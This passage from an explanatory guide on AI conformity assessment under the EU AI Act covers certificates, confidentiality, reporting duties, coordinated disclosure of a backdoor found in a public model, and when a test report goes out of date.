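| Origin of the recorded traffic, attack types and gaps, such as rare timing attacks | Dataset provenance | Technical documentation, Article 11 and Annex IV |
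| Detection rate, delays and performance under noise | Validation evidence | Technical documentation, Article 11 and Annex IV |
| Versions of the models, rules, code and data | Version control | Record-keeping, Articles 12 and 18 |

An assessor can follow these links from Article 15 to the attacks that the testers ran. They can also use the version records to trace a detection rate back to the network and the data that produced it.

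But Buscemi and colleagues publish no measured results or pass limits for the Scania system. Some entries describe work the engineers have done, such as the artificial attacks, and others describe work they should do, such as monitoring changes in network traffic. The mapping covers whether adversarial testing took place but not how strong the attacks were, so a badly tuned PGD attack could fill the row on red teaming. Similarly, SHAP scores show that the system has explanations, but a laboratory still has to test whether they are faithful.

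The example's legal status is also unclear. Buscemi and colleagues treat the system as high-risk, but Jacobs and colleagues point out that no assessment procedure under the AI Act currently applies to AI in vehicles. So Scania could not yet take the file to a notified body for a certificate under the Act, though the case is a useful model for organising evidence.

### Certificates, refusals and confidentiality

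If a system needs a notified body, as many face-recognition systems do, the assessment ends with a certificate or a refusal. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives the rules for both. The certificate contains the developer's name and address, the conclusions, any conditions and the data needed to identify the system. The certificate and its annexes must together contain everything relevant for evaluating compliance. The notified body must give detailed reasons for a refusal, including what was wrong with the training data if that was the cause.

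The notified body can't keep its decisions to itself. Under *Article 45*, it has to report them to the authority that designated it, and some of them to its competitors. A laboratory that works directly for a developer has no such duty:

| Who reports | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory working for a developer | The developer | The full report |
| Laboratory working for a notified body | The notified body | Test results for the assessment |
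| Notified body | The developer | A certificate, or a refusal with detailed reasons |
| Notified body | The authority that designated it | All certificates, refusals, restrictions, suspensions and withdrawals |
| Notified body | Other notified bodies | Refused, restricted, suspended and withdrawn certificates, and on request those it has issued |
| Developer | Market surveillance authority | Documentation and data; source code only under stricter conditions |

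Notified bodies that assess the same types of AI must also tell one another about relevant problems behind negative results. If one refuses a face-recognition system because it accepts masks, the others can test similar systems with masks. They must still protect confidential information.

Market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, have wider powers. Article 74 of the Act gives them full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. They can also demand the source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. If a market surveillance authority asks a notified body about an assessment, the notified body must report the request to the authority that designated it.

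ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to keep what it learns during a test confidential unless the customer has published it or agreed to its release. If the law requires the laboratory to disclose any of it, the laboratory must tell the customer, unless the law forbids telling them. A laboratory that finds a dangerous fault in the speed-limit camera therefore can't normally send the result to a regulator on its own initiative.

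Few developers would hand over their weights without this rule, but it also means a company can receive a poor report and carry on selling the product. The laboratory can reduce this risk with a contract clause that lets it warn the authorities about a serious danger if the company doesn't act by an agreed date. EU whistleblower law, which covers breaches of the AI Act, may also give individual employees some protection.

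### When other companies use the same model

Suppose the laboratory finds a backdoor in the camera's network and traces it to a public model that the company downloaded and trained further. Other companies may have built products on the same model, and their customers are at risk as well. Security researchers handle this with coordinated disclosure:

1. The laboratory gets the customer's permission to share the finding, ideally through a clause in the original contract.
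2. It privately tells whoever maintains the public model and provides enough detail to reproduce the fault.
3. They agree on a deadline for a repair. For ordinary software, 90 days is common.
4. The maintainer warns known users and publishes a repaired model.
5. The laboratory publishes the details, or leaves out the exact trigger if many products still contain the backdoor.

The last two steps are harder for neural networks than for software. A company can usually install a software patch, but if it has trained the public model further, its weights differ from the original's. It then has to start again from the repaired model or try to remove the backdoor from its own, and retest. The hash of the original model helps the company find out whether it is affected, if it recorded the hash before changing the weights.

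European law requires some reports from manufacturers, but not from their laboratories. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, as well as severe incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A backdoor that only a laboratory has triggered doesn't count as one that attackers are exploiting. The Act doesn't cover cars or medical devices because they have their own rules.

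### What does the public see?

The public rarely sees a private test report. A company may publish one sentence from it, such as "independently tested for robustness", without stating the test conditions.

The AI Act will make slightly more information public. Developers must register most listed high-risk systems in an EU database and include the details of any certificate. Entries for police, migration and border control systems are not public. For other registered systems, a buyer will be able to check whether a certificate exists and when it expires, but developers don't have to include the laboratory's test report. The Digital Services Act goes further by requiring the largest online platforms to publish their yearly audit reports, though they may remove confidential information.

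Public institutes sometimes publish much more. For example, the report on the first joint exercise of the international network of AI institutes, described earlier, named the model and explained why the institutes' scores differed. Readers could therefore tell faults in the test software from weaknesses in the model.

Full publication also has drawbacks, since developers can train on published test questions and attackers can reuse published attacks. A reasonable compromise for products would be a public summary with the version, the tested conditions, the results with their uncertainties, the decision rule and a list of what the laboratory didn't test. In the specimen, most of this fits on one page without revealing any photographs or weights.

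### When does a report go out of date?

A test report has no expiry date because it describes one version of the system on the dates of the test. *Article 44* of the AI Act limits a certificate to four years for listed uses and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can extend the certificate after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body has to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the developer corrects the problem by a deadline. Developers can appeal.

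A certificate can also become useless much earlier if the developer substantially modifies the system, because the law treats the result as a new system that needs a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. *Recital 128* of the Act gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

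Some systems keep learning after sale. *Article 43.4* exempts changes to these systems from a new conformity assessment if the developer planned the changes in advance, had them assessed and described them in the technical documentation. The developer therefore has a reason to describe future changes broadly. A notified body should ask for testable limits, such as a maximum error rate in each weather condition after every update.

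The line between a routine update and a substantial modification is still unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) illustrates this with a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds an analysis of video recordings, the change is probably substantial. That would make the retailer the legal provider of the new system, with all of a developer's duties. If the retailer only retrains the system on the past year's applications, or the supplier replaces the language model inside it, the answer depends on what the first assessment covered and how the system's behaviour changes.

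The think tank CERRE wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples. It received support or input for this series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Its members would benefit from fewer reassessments, but clearer rules would also help laboratories. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. A developer with a certificate must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether to require a new assessment or add a supplement to the certificate. A developer that assesses its own system makes this decision alone.

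EU guidance on product rules says that developers needn't repeat tests on aspects of a product that a change does not affect, even if the change is a substantial modification. This saves a lot of work when a company replaces a camera's housing, but much less when it retrains the camera's neural network, because the developer can't tell from the new weights which outputs have changed.

The laboratory can measure this directly by running both versions on the same photographs. Suppose versions 2.3 and 2.4 each misread 14 of 2,000 signs in fog, but only four signs are misread by both. The error rate is unchanged, yet the new version makes ten new errors and corrects ten old ones. The JRC, the Commission's research service, discusses a similar comparison of individual answers for modified general-purpose models. It also considers indirect measures based on how the developer changed the model,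 which might reduce the testing needed.

A report can go out of date even if nobody changes the tested system. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's supplier retrains it under a plan that the original assessment covered, so the update probably isn't a substantial modification. But the risk scores now mean something slightly different, and the second system may raise alarms too late. The second system's weights still match the hash in its test report, but the laboratory never tested it with the new scores.
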